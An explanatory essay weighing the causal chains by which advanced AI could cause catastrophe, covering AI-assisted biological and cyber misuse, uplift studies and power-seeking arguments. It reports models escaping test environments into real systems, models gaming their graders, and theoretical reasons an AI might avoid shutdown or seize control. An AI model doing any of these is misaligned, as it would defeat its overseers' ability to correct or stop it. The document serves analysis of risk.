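# How well founded are the causal chains to catastrophe from advanced AI, and what research follows without firm probabilities?

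## What is a causal chain to catastrophe, and what would make one well founded?

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that Anthropic and its rival OpenAI were "gambling with our lives" in a race to build self-improving superintelligence. The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend), replied that Coxon was right and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. In *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), VandeHei and Allen said Congress needed to hear these warnings but called them "impossible to validate or appraise".

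A claim that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe rests on a causal chain, an ordered series of steps, or links, that must all occur for the catastrophe to follow. Appraising such a warning means examining those links, but much of the reaction to Coxon was about the speakers. Two current Anthropic employees agreed with him in public, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to pause AI development, and critics accused both companies of talking up their products to raise their valuations, though Coxon had denied that this was a "marketing stunt". People who work with unreleased models know things that outsiders don't, which is a reason to listen to them on what the systems can do. It is much less of a reason to defer to them on other links that some of the chains include, such as how a pandemic spreads or whether a society recovers from one.

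### Four outcomes

The word "doom" covers several outcomes, and they need different evidence.

- **Catastrophe** here means an event or process that kills a large share of humanity or permanently takes away its ability to govern itself.
- **Existential catastrophe** means human extinction, or a loss of humanity's prospects from which there is no recovery.
- **Extinction** means that no living human remains.
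- **Disempowerment** means the permanent loss of humanity's influence over its own future, with or without deaths.

Authors define catastrophe differently. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, counts several million deaths or a severe disruption of the global order as catastrophic. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, set the threshold at harm to roughly a tenth of the world's population, some 800 million people, with recovery still possible. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, uses "catastrophe" only for existential cases.

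The September alarm shows how people confuse these outcomes. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* set the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's odds of human extinction beside the odds that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave for things going "really, really badly", as if the two men had answered the same question. People can make the same mistake with arguments. Suppose somebody shows that AI could help a terrorist start a pandemic that kills a billion people. That would be a catastrophe by any of the death tolls above. To show that it could lead to extinction, they would also have to explain what kills the remaining seven billion people, who would be scattered over every continent and living in very different conditions.

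Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, put the gap into a formula. Let C be an acute, civilisation-scale catastrophe caused through AI, E any existential outcome, and Q the chance that humanity avoids every existential outcome once C has happened. Then

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C)

If, to use invented numbers, C has a 10% chance and Q is 95%, the first term is 0.5%. Reading the 10% as the chance of extinction by that route would overstate that chance by a factor of at least twenty. The second term covers existential outcomes that occur without an acute catastrophe, such as a slow and permanent loss of influence.

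That second term also prevents the opposite mistake of treating human survival as proof that nothing existential has happened. Humans could remain numerous and prosperous and still be unable to change course. Whether this would be an existential loss is partly a question of values, as Sienicki and Sienicki concede, because somebody has to judge which kinds of influence matter, and whose.

### Six links

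Most of the proposed routes to catastrophe fit a general chain of six links:

1. A capability exists, for instance the ability to design a pathogen or break into a power grid.
2. Someone or something has the aim to misuse it.
3. That person or system gets the access it needs, such as a laboratory, money, credentials or a network connection.
4. Defences fail.
5. The harm spreads to the scale claimed.
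6. Recovery fails.

A chain to existential catastrophe needs the last link, but a chain to mass death can stop at the fifth. Sienicki and Sienicki lay out a similar sequence and insist that each transition in it needs its own argument. They allow that some steps may happen together, or that the permanent loss may come during the disaster instead of after it.

The 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States involved no modern AI, but they show why it is useful to examine each link in a causal chain separately. Letters carrying purified spores killed five people and infected 17 others. Investigators concluded that the perpetrator had expert knowledge and highly sophisticated laboratory equipment. The capability, the aim and the access were therefore all present, and no defence stopped the letters from arriving. The chain broke at the fifth link because anthrax very rarely spreads from person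 to person.

Few published warnings are this explicit. Chin, whose paper discusses the anthrax case, complains that people mostly describe the risk of extinction from AI in "vague and *a priori* terms", without the concrete steps that would lead from present systems to a threat to humanity. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, found a related gap in more technical work, where public scenarios tend to cover a single domain, such as cyberattack, and don't usually trace the full path from the source of danger to the harm.

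To remedy this, Chin draws the pathway for six kinds of risk, naming in each the hazard, the event that releases it and the consequence. This works better for some risks than for others. For a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, Chin had to borrow the steps from a work of fiction, and acknowledges that some readers will find them unrealistic. Chin also gives only one scenario per risk and no probabilities, which limits what anyone can conclude from a scenario, for or against the risk. A detailed scenario is always less likely than the general claim it illustrates, because any added detail could turn out otherwise, so refuting one scenario doesn't rule out other routes to the same outcome. But a general claim is seriously weakened if nobody can produce even one plausible set of steps for it.

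### Three families of chain

The chains fall into three families, according to where the harmful push comes from.

In the first, people misuse AI for malicious ends, and the system may work exactly as its makers designed it. The most important factor is uplift, which is how much the system raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task above what it would be with the tools they already had.

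In the second, AI systems seize control. These chains start with misalignment, meaning that a system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. Next comes power-seeking, where the system acquires resources, access or influence beyond what anyone granted it, as a means to some other aim. The chains end in loss of control, when people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that matter to them. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith set out a well-known version in six premises. Chin compares such a takeover to the Chilean coup of September 1973, when the military overthrew Salvador Allende's elected government only six months after his coalition had increased its share of the vote. The comparison shows how quickly an established order can lose control to a coordinated group. But Chile's officers already had weapons and did not have to gain access to them, and their dictatorship ended after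 17 years, so the coup is not a precedent for a permanent loss of control.

The third family, gradual loss of control, needs no villain of either sort. Companies and governments hand decisions to AI systems because the systems are cheaper or faster, and those that hold back fall behind. Over time people lose the practical means of objecting. The six links fit this family loosely, since competition replaces an aim and the defences fall out of use instead of being breached. Whether the result is catastrophic then depends on the last link, because people who have delegated a decision can often take it back. Chin's analogue is the Flash Crash of May 6, 2010, in which trading algorithms reacting to one another helped wipe almost $1 trillion off American shares. Trading had shifted to machines over years, but the market fell within minutes and rebounded in under half an hour.

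Real events may not fit neatly into one of these categories. Grey and Segerie, who use nearly the same division, cite an analysis of more than 1,600 documented AI risks in which many fitted no single category. Bales gives a reason to expect mixtures: a society already weakened by disinformation, unemployment and cyberattacks would be slower to notice an attempted takeover and worse at agreeing on a response.

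### What holds a link up

A link can have four kinds of support.

- **Observed**: it has happened in use. Within roughly a week of each other in the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that models of theirs had escaped from test environments and entered real computer systems without authorisation, as Fortune recounts. For the access link, and for the failure of at least one defence, that is an observation.
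- **Tested**: experiments show it. AI developers routinely test whether a model could help with steps towards a weapon or an attack.
- **Extrapolated**: it projects a trend. Coxon's statement that AI systems will "soon" be able to hack anything belongs here, since his evidence was the pace of progress so far.
- **Argued**: reasoning alone supports it. The classic case for a sudden takeover combines the claim that a system of any intelligence could have almost any goal with the claim that power is useful for nearly all goals. Its proponents, Chin notes, typically don't spell out the physical steps.

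These labels record how far a link lies from direct evidence, not whether it is true. A sound argument can support a link better than an observation of the wrong thing. Tests mislead most easily when readers take them as evidence about the whole chain. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks (2025)* quotes a safety policy in which one developer acknowledges that its tests assess whether a model could uniquely enable an essential part of the route to a catastrophe, while the full route involves numerous elements outside the model. Touzet and colleagues likewise regard capability scores in general as inputs to an estimate of risk, not as the estimate itself.

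The later links are the hardest to support, because nobody can test extinction by experiment. Sienicki and Sienicki suggest measuring narrower things, such as how often overseers detect a specified dangerous behaviour in time, and how often they then stop it. Even good figures would describe present systems and small disruptions, and somebody would still have to argue that they apply to future systems and larger disruptions.

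### How the links add up

The chance of a whole chain is the product of the chances of its links, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier ones have occurred. A chain therefore cannot be more probable than its least probable necessary link. Six links at 90% each give the chain a chance of about 53%, while five at 95% and one at 2% give it about 1.5%.

The same holds for how well founded a chain is. If everyone agrees that five links each have a 95% chance, but informed people can say only that the sixth has a chance between 1% and 90%, the chance of the whole chain is anywhere from under 1% to about 70%. More work on the first five links will hardly narrow that range, and strong evidence for them can lead readers to overlook how wide it is.

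Multiplying probabilities goes wrong when people forget to condition each one on the earlier links. Two safety checks that each miss one attack in ten will together miss one in a hundred if their failures are unrelated. If both rely on the same AI model and share its blind spots, they may miss the same attacks, which would leave the combined miss rate at one in ten. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that layered safeguards can fail together in this way if they share data, infrastructure or a mistaken assumption.

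The probability of catastrophe rises, however, when several chains lead to it. Three independent chains with a 5% chance each give about a 14% chance that at least one reaches catastrophe, so a person can doubt each chain and still have reason to worry about the total risk. If the three chains could only occur together, because they all depend on the same breakthrough, the total would be 5%. Interaction of the kind Bales describes can raise the total again by making each chain more likely than it seemed when considered alone.

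### Chains about an unknown future

These percentages combine two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is the randomness of a known process, such as rolling a fair die, where more study of the die won't help predict the next roll. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, so investigation can in principle reduce it. For example, if a coin's bias is unknown, enough tosses will reveal it.

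According to Touzet and colleagues, uncertainty about advanced AI is largely epistemic. There are few past cases to count, outside researchers often cannot examine the models, and developers fit the systems to data instead of assembling them from parts they understand. A stated probability therefore means something different here than in aviation, where an accident rate summarises a great many flights. Axios observed that a researcher's 10% chance of doom can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about something without precedent, though the public hears it as the same kind of figure as an airline's accident rate.

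Under deep uncertainty, people cannot agree on the model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. AI risk involves some of each disagreement. Researchers dispute whether capable systems tend to seek power at all, which is a disagreement about the model. If they settled that, they could still disagree about value, such as whether a comfortable but powerless humanity would have lost what matters.

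A threat model, in Bales's usage, is a systematic assessment of particular mechanisms by which AI might lead to catastrophe. Bales distinguishes two ways of building one, which are to assess how plausible certain claims about the future are, or to assume those claims and work out what would follow. Bales does the second, assuming among other things that no single actor comes to dominate the world, that change stays slow enough for people to follow, and that no AI agent has limitless ambitions. Bales also deliberately sets aside the chance that AI's benefits cancel out the harms.

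This is a legitimate way to proceed. Bales compares it to NASA's studies of how a mission could fail, in which engineers look for failures plausible enough to deserve attention without claiming that any will occur. But the result is conditional on the assumptions. Turning it into a forecast requires multiplying by the chance that they hold, and people who quote threat models often omit that step. How much support a chain needs therefore depends on its purpose. A plausible mechanism with several links supported only by argument may be enough to justify investigating it, but it is far from enough to support a figure like Hubinger's.

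Support for a link can also change quickly. When Bales finished the paper in February 2025, the hacking abilities of language models still looked rudimentary, and claims about their danger relied on extrapolation. About a year and a half later, two companies reported that their own models had got into real computer systems without permission.

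## Could AI help people cause mass death?

In the misuse chains, a person who wants to cause mass death gets some of the ability to do so from an AI system. The two main cases are a biological attack and a cyberattack on services that keep people alive, such as electricity, water and hospitals. Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* identifies bioweapons and cyberattacks as the most worrying near-term weapons, because software can do much of the work, the damage could be great and they are becoming easier to obtain. A biological attack has the shorter route to mass death, because a pathogen that passes from person to person keeps multiplying without further effort by the attacker.

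### Seven stages of a biological attack

Someone has to intend the attack, know how to carry it out, obtain the materials, produce the agent and release it. The agent then has to spread, and the public response has to fail.

AI affects knowledge most directly. A chatbot can explain a method, answer follow-up questions and suggest why something went wrong. The same help is useful in production, though someone still has to do the work by hand. A chatbot cannot supply materials, but it can help people buy them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russia-based procurement manager who used Claude, the company's model, to find intermediaries and draft orders for goods with both civilian and military uses. The goods included sensors and oxygen systems, so the case is only indirect evidence about pathogens.

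AI probably does little to create the intent to kill. After release, the spread depends on the pathogen and on how people live, and defenders can use AI as well. An attacker's AI could affect the spread only before release, by helping to design a pathogen worse than natural ones. There is little evidence that AI can do this. Researchers reported in *Science* in 2026 that a language model trained on genetic sequences had generated working viruses of a kind that infects bacteria, not people. In *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?*, the pseudonymous blogger eukaryote (2026) doubts that they were truly new, and compares the model to one that produces a variant of a poem after seeing 134 copies of it in training.

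### What novices can do with a chatbot

Uplift studies compare people who have AI with people who have only the internet. The results depend heavily on the task participants are given.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices eight sets of biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices without it. Those with AI also beat experts, who had used the internet but no AI, on three of the four sets with expert scores. Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models despite their safeguards. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting the most out of them.

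Mistakes matter much more in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public randomised trial of novices doing hands-on work of this kind. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters, as well as the internet. The other 76 had only the internet. Both groups received training only in safety and how to use a chatbot. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core tasks.

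The AI group did make more progress, with a larger share of them than of the other group reaching the step in question for 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. On one task, 69% of the AI group succeeded against 55% of the others, a gap that fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model.

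One reading of this trial is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people gain by practice and can't easily get from text. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found another part of the explanation in the participants' chat logs and notebooks. One task began with planning that people could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as getting an important part of this planning right, but the notebooks showed that only 29 went on to use a plan that could have worked. Twelve of those 29 completed the task, a success rate of 41% at the hands-on stage, compared with the 21% implied by the original count. Many of the others had followed bad advice from the models, and the 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes.

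The 41% figure is probably too high, since the people who planned well may also have been more capable at the bench. But the reanalysis still weakens the case for treating the 2025 result as a lasting limit. Repeating the trial with current models would be more informative than further argument about the old one. A repeat with the same design would still leave out the materials stage, because Hong and colleagues provided a fully equipped laboratory and the supplies.

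*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon study in which 527 non-experts planned whole chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Most played a lone attacker with $7,500 who aimed to cause at least 100 casualties. Some had a pre-release AI model from the start, some had only a search engine, and some planned without the model and then revised with it. Experts graded the plans without knowing which ones involved AI. An improvement counted as material only if it was statistically significant and at least 10% of the grading scale, both for new plans and for revised ones.

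Only the radiological scenario met that standard, and biology showed the least uplift of the four. Amazon then added safeguards, and the model no longer crossed the threshold when retested. Gupta and colleagues recount an earlier, much smaller exercise in which the research organisation RAND also found no significant difference in quality between biological attack plans made with and without models from the summer of 2023.

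If knowledge is only one of several obstacles, Amazon's result is consistent with the fourfold gain that Zhang and colleagues found. A correct answer to a hard question earns full credit on a test, but it may do little for a plan that fails at another step. Neither result measures anything close to catastrophe. Grey and Segerie's threshold, the death of a tenth of humanity, is eight million times Amazon's minimum of 100 casualties. The one kind of weapon for which Amazon found uplift is not contagious, so the causal chain would stop at the same link as it did for the anthrax letters.

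### "Shown to help" and "could not be ruled out"

Hong and colleagues' interval of 0.74 to 2.62 includes 1, which would mean no effect, so their trial did not show that AI helps. It also includes 2, so the trial did not rule out that AI doubles a novice's chance of success on a typical task. People can therefore quote the trial accurately either to reassure the public or to alarm it.

The small number of successes makes this problem worse. Before the trial, experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. Hong and colleagues calculated that so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

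Anthropic has not ruled out that its current models could meaningfully assist a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. It wrote that its 2025 models were clearly "well below the threshold" for this, but that the evidence for its current models "is no longer certain", and it has put stronger restrictions on them as a precaution. This is not a finding that Claude can help people make biological weapons, but it does mean that tests can no longer confidently rule out such help. The models may have become dangerous, or they may do well on the tests and still be unable to help with the parts of the work that matter.

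Amazon's finding of no material biological uplift doesn't contradict this, because Amazon tested people with little training and Anthropic was writing about sophisticated users. Sophisticated users might get more out of the same model because they can tell good advice from bad.

### Trained scientists

Anthropic also published five cases of researchers who used Claude for work that could support biological weapons. It believes no company had published such evidence before. In one case, a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application to study, at a military research institute, how a mosquito-borne virus could become more transmissible. In another, a researcher spent weeks with Claude planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The filters limited the researcher to Anthropic's weakest models, and the company judged the help mostly clerical. In a third, the newer Opus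 5 model drafted a complete grant application on poxviruses in about an hour. The other two projects, on venoms and toxins, went ahead largely unimpeded because Anthropic had designed its filter to stop novices from making known weapons, not to stop research on new compounds.

All five cases involved working scientists, and Anthropic does not assert that they meant harm. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the findings before publication, called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" at work, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. The published details don't establish that, and much of this research could equally serve vaccines or medicines. But even if the individual scientists are innocent, their programme may not be. Anthropic notes that most of the thousands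 of researchers in the Soviet Union's Biopreparat programme believed they were doing basic or defensive work.

These cases matter because the trials have studied novices, while people like these already have the training, laboratories and materials. An AI system that sped up their work on transmissible pathogens could raise the risk without involving any novice, and perhaps without anyone intending harm, because a pathogen can escape from a laboratory by accident. It is far less clear how much AI adds for such people, who could do much of the work without it. A government also has an obvious reason not to release a disease that would reach its own population.

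### Why have there been so few attacks?

The main objection to the biological chain is that few groups have ever tried to cause mass death with a pathogen, and those that tried mostly struggled with the practical work. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and scientifically trained members, but its attempts with anthrax and botulinum toxin in the early 1990s killed nobody, as far as anyone knows. It turned to a chemical weapon, sarin, and killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway in 1995. If the obstacle was a lack of practical skill, an AI that produces text may not remove it. MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026) notes that quite a few scientists think the present safeguards are enough.

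Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, reply that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only foundational laboratory skills, so inexperience is a poor safeguard. They draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience at SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit.

The results of the 2025 trial partly support both sides. More than half of the novices who had only the internet succeeded at a task that the researchers had expected to be hard without a mentor, which supports Jia and colleagues. But only nine of the 153 participants finished the core tasks, even with a ready-made laboratory and eight weeks of unlimited attempts. Novices seem able to learn foundational skills one at a time but still have difficulty combining them.

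The reply has a second part, which is that AI could increase the number of people who try. The expected number of successful attacks a year is roughly

people who want to do it × share who try × share of attempts that succeed

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people want to cause mass death, one in 1,000 of them tries in a given year, and one attempt in 1,000 succeeds. That gives an average of one success every 1,000 years. If AI doubles the success rate, the average becomes one every 500 years. If AI also persuades ten times as many people to try, it becomes one every 50 years. The true increase should be smaller, because the newcomers would probably be less able and less careful than those who would have tried anyway, and police would have more plots to discover.

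Uplift trials measure only the last of the three factors. Touzet and colleagues similarly list attackers' behaviour among the things that capability tests often miss. The historical record doesn't settle the matter either, because there would have been few attempts if hardly anybody wanted to cause a plague, and also if many people wanted to but thought it was beyond them. AI changes little in the first case, but in the second, past rarity is a poor guide because it depended on a difficulty that AI may be reducing.

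### From break-ins to deaths

The early links are much better supported for cyberattacks. Between December 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic disrupted operations by suspected state spies, criminals and politically motivated hackers who had used Claude, often to carry out the intrusions and not just to ask for advice. One group, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations and had AI agents rebuild its malware whenever security products detected it. A criminal group stole data belonging to roughly 200 organisations by breaking into one software supplier. In another attack, the intruders went from one stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Anthropic writes that campaigns like these would have needed many skilled operators only a year earlier.

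The aims in these cases were spying, theft and extortion. The case that came closest to a physical service was at an energy company, where the intruders claimed they could control the current in customers' home car chargers.

To get from there to mass death, an attacker would have to disable services that people cannot live without, in many places at once, and keep them disabled while engineers tried to restore them. Staff can often run equipment by hand, and hospitals have generators. Malicious software can spread between computers, but it doesn't infect people as a pathogen does, so deaths would build up only while the outage lasted. The usual attackers also have reason to avoid this much damage, because extortionists need victims who can still pay and spies want to go unnoticed. A government at war might well want to shut down an enemy's power and water, which makes war the most plausible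 setting for this chain.

AI weakens some of these obstacles by reducing the effort needed to attack each additional target. Shared software also helps the attacker, because one flaw can give access to thousands of systems. It is harder to argue that the outage would last long. Martin describes a "cascading collapse" in which a virus aimed at one country's financial system spreads through AI-dependent networks, and tens of millions of people lose access to their money and to essential services. The scenario ends in economic collapse and slow recovery, but Martin does not explain how large numbers of people would die. Martin acknowledges that the report's ratings of how likely and how severe its scenarios are come from intuition.

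AI's hacking ability is improving quickly. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes work by Lyptus Research, which measured how long a human would need for the hacking tasks that AI can complete. That time rose from 30 seconds for a 2019 model to about three hours for the best models of early 2026, and since 2024 it has doubled every 5.7 months. The trend supports a forecast of more and better intrusions, but not an estimate of how long an intrusion would cut off a city's water.

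### How long safeguards can hold a capability back

Anthropic could ban the accounts it caught because Claude runs on computers the company controls. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the parameters, run the model on their own machines, change it and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the downloaded copies.

Developers' safeguards can therefore contain a capability for roughly as long as open models take to catch up with the best closed ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, in a finding dated October 16, 2026, puts this lag at six to seven months for cyber capabilities. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), puts it at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. On the Lyptus trend, the length of the tasks models can manage doubles about every half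 year, so open models would manage tasks about half as long as the best closed ones can.

A model half a year behind the frontier can still do damage. Epoch AI also reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before the fixes had reached users, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. The nonprofit SaferAI found that the model's predecessor, GLM-5.2, refused none of the offensive-cyber or sensitive biology tasks it received, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

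In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI was speeding up cyberattacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, interprets the agencies as believing that nobody can now restrict powerful hacking tools to benign users, and agrees. That goes a little too far if it means that restricting the best models is pointless, because defenders can use a six-month delay to find and repair flaws. The same delay helps less in biology, where developing and distributing a vaccine or stockpiling protective equipment can easily take longer. People can also get around restrictions before any open model catches up. In Anthropic's virus case, the platform the researchers used took the questions that Claude would refuse and sent them to a competitor's more permissive model.

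### Grading the links

Most links in the cyber chain have been observed, but the two that would turn break-ins into mass death rest on argument. The biological chain is less certain in the middle, at materials and production, but its later links, including spread, have already occurred naturally on a large scale. Better evidence on production would therefore change an estimate of the biological risk more than if spread were also in doubt.

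| Link | Biological attack | Cyberattack on essential services |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Observed, but in very few groups | Observed for spying and theft; argued for mass killing |
| Knowledge | Tested: AI greatly improves novices' answers | Observed |
| Materials or access | Argued: the laboratory trial provided the materials | Observed: intruders steal credentials and use them |
| Production | Tested: no clear gain in finished work from 2025 models; extrapolated for newer ones | Observed: AI agents build and repair malicious software |
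| Release or break-in | Tested on paper only, with no material uplift | Observed for companies and government bodies; argued for many essential services at once |
| Spread | Observed in natural pandemics; argued for a pathogen made with AI's help | Argued |
| Failed response | Observed in part, since COVID-19 killed millions; argued for a large share of humanity | Argued |

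## Would AI systems seek power that nobody gave them?

In the misuse chains, a person wants to do harm, but for an AI system to seize control without such a person, the system itself must have an aim that leads it to take power. The argument that this could happen is older than today's chatbots, and it doesn't require the system to be conscious, angry or cruel.

### From a test score to a grab for power

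The argument has four steps:

1. Training selects for success on measured tasks. Developers don't write aims into a model. They choose a score, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers in whatever direction raises it.
2. The resulting aims may differ from the intended ones, because several different tendencies can earn the same score.
3. Most aims are easier to reach with more money, computing power and influence, and harder to reach once somebody has switched the system off.
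4. A system capable enough to work this out will try to acquire those things and to stay switched on, even at people's expense.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues gave a small-scale example of an AI system learning a different goal from the intended one. They trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the right-hand end. It could still run and jump as well as before, but it had learned to go right instead of to get the coin. Both behaviors had earned the same score in training.

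The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the claim about money, computing power and survival its usual name, instrumental convergence, meaning that very different final aims lead to the same means. A system trying to cure a disease and one trying to win at chess would both do better with more computers, and neither could finish if someone turned it off.

Most of the dispute is about the fourth step. An agent doesn't necessarily pursue everything that would be useful to it, and it can pursue something without taking it from anyone.

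### Two ways to make the case

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make the strongest case that AI systems would seek power nobody gave them in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that a system that stops at the first obstacle scores worse on hard tasks than one that finds a way round, so training for skill also produces a system that behaves as though it wants to succeed. What it will want is much harder to foresee. Evolution favoured human ancestors who sought out energy-rich food, and their descendants invented sucralose, which tastes sweet and provides almost no energy. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the preferences of AI systems to have a similarly loose connection to the training scores that shaped them. They argue that very few of the possible preferences would be best satisfied by a world with flourishing humans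 in it.

On this view, people could die as a side effect. UnHerd's *What the tech giants aren't telling us* (2025), which discusses the book, points out that humans have nearly driven chimpanzees extinct without meaning to. A superintelligent system would also have a reason to act against people, because people could switch it off or build a rival.

This version of the argument doesn't depend on any particular aim, so showing that one kind of aim is harmless doesn't refute it. But it applies to systems far more capable than people, and it is strongest for aims with no natural stopping point. The comparison with evolution is also inexact, because nobody was inspecting evolution's results, whereas developers can test a model, change the training data and try again. How reassuring this is depends on whether a model that behaves well while people can correct it would still behave well once they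 can't.

Paul Christiano's version needs fewer assumptions about strange preferences. Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports on the Toronto lectures at which he warned of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. The worry is that this training rewards a model for getting a high score rather than for helping, and that models are learning to game the grading. A model that has learned to pursue the score could also get it by controlling the grader, or the people who check the grader.

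The two versions differ on how much better grading would help. If the trouble comes from rewarding the wrong things, rewarding the right things should help. According to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano thinks that fixing the ways models cheat and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. On Yudkowsky and Soares's account, better grading is less reassuring because even a perfect score would not show which preferences produced it.

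### Can a machine want anything?

A common reply is that machines have no wants. Cashmore writes in *AI Can Destroy Humanity. But Why Would It?* (2026) that people imagine AI rising against humanity because they attribute to it human emotions and drives that it lacks. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman doubts that cameras, sensors and mechanical limbs could give a machine hunger, fear or desire. He adds in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) that present systems improve only relative to objectives that people supply.

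Klainerman mainly disputes the prediction of runaway self-improvement. The point that people supply an AI's objectives is a weak objection to power-seeking, because the argument for power-seeking starts from the same assumption. According to that argument, the trouble comes from the difference between what people wanted and what they managed to measure.

Timothy Gowers, a mathematician who won the Fields Medal, used to hold a version of the "no wants" view and has given it up. In a conversation with Yudkowsky in January 2025, his main argument was that an AI could want to kill everyone only if it had wants, and that it was far from clear that it would have any. He later agreed to advise a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety, decided that he ought to think harder about the subject, and read Yudkowsky and Soares's book within 24 hours. By the time of *How worried should we be about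 extinction risk from AI?* (2026), he regarded such arguments as "layer-1", meaning that they occur to people first and have well-known answers.

Part of the change was a matter of definition. Cheung, in *Anthropomorphize AI, but first learn what 'AI wants' means*, quotes Gowers as meaning by wants only "outward behaviour that it is reasonable to think of as fulfilling aims", with no felt urge behind it. People already talk in this way about a cat that scratches at the door. Cheung sets out the resulting estimate as a product:

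P(extinction) = P(W) × P(K given W) × P(A given K and W)

W means that an AI system has wants at all, K that it wants people dead, and A that it has the means to kill them. Gowers puts P(W) at "basically 100%".

That figure is reasonable on this definition, but it is also easy to reach, since even a chess program that defends its queen behaves as though it wants to win, and nobody considers it dangerous. Defining wants by behaviour removes a bad objection, but it moves nearly all the uncertainty to the next factor, which is what the system wants and how far it will go to get it. Read literally, K is also narrower than the danger Yudkowsky and Soares describe, in which a system can kill people while being indifferent to them.

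The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed judging this sort of talk by whether treating a system as having beliefs and aims helps to predict what it does. Cheung uses this test to separate weak anthropomorphism, which uses human terms to make predictions, from strong anthropomorphism, which assumes that the system resembles a human in every respect. Strong anthropomorphism can lead to complacency as easily as to alarm. For example, someone might reason that no human would commit crimes over a pointless test, and conclude that an AI wouldn't either.

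### What the theorems prove

Some researchers have tried to prove that power-seeking is the normal case. A simple example gives the idea. Suppose an agent can let someone switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or can stay on and choose among *n* others. If it ranks all *n* + 1 outcomes at random, each is equally likely to be its favourite, so the chance that it does best by staying on is

n / (n + 1)

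If an agent that stays on can reach nine outcomes, that figure is 90%. Turner, Smith and colleagues proved much more general results in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They showed that, in a broad class of simplified environments, most ways of assigning rewards make it best to keep more options open.

The example's result also depends heavily on its set-up. Counting shutdown as a single outcome is a choice. If the agent cares about what happens after shutdown, and there are nine ways for that to go too, the chance that it prefers to avoid shutdown falls from 90% to 50%. The example gives the agent random preferences, whereas developers train models towards particular behaviour. "Power" here means having options, which an agent can keep open without taking anything from anyone.

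In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to work out what an agent with randomly chosen desires would tend to do. Gallow found that such an agent would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve its present desires or allow more choices later. The analysis did not establish a bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list of convergent means, such as acquiring resources. Gallow concluded that the three biases give at best weak support to the claim that superintelligence would probably bring catastrophe.

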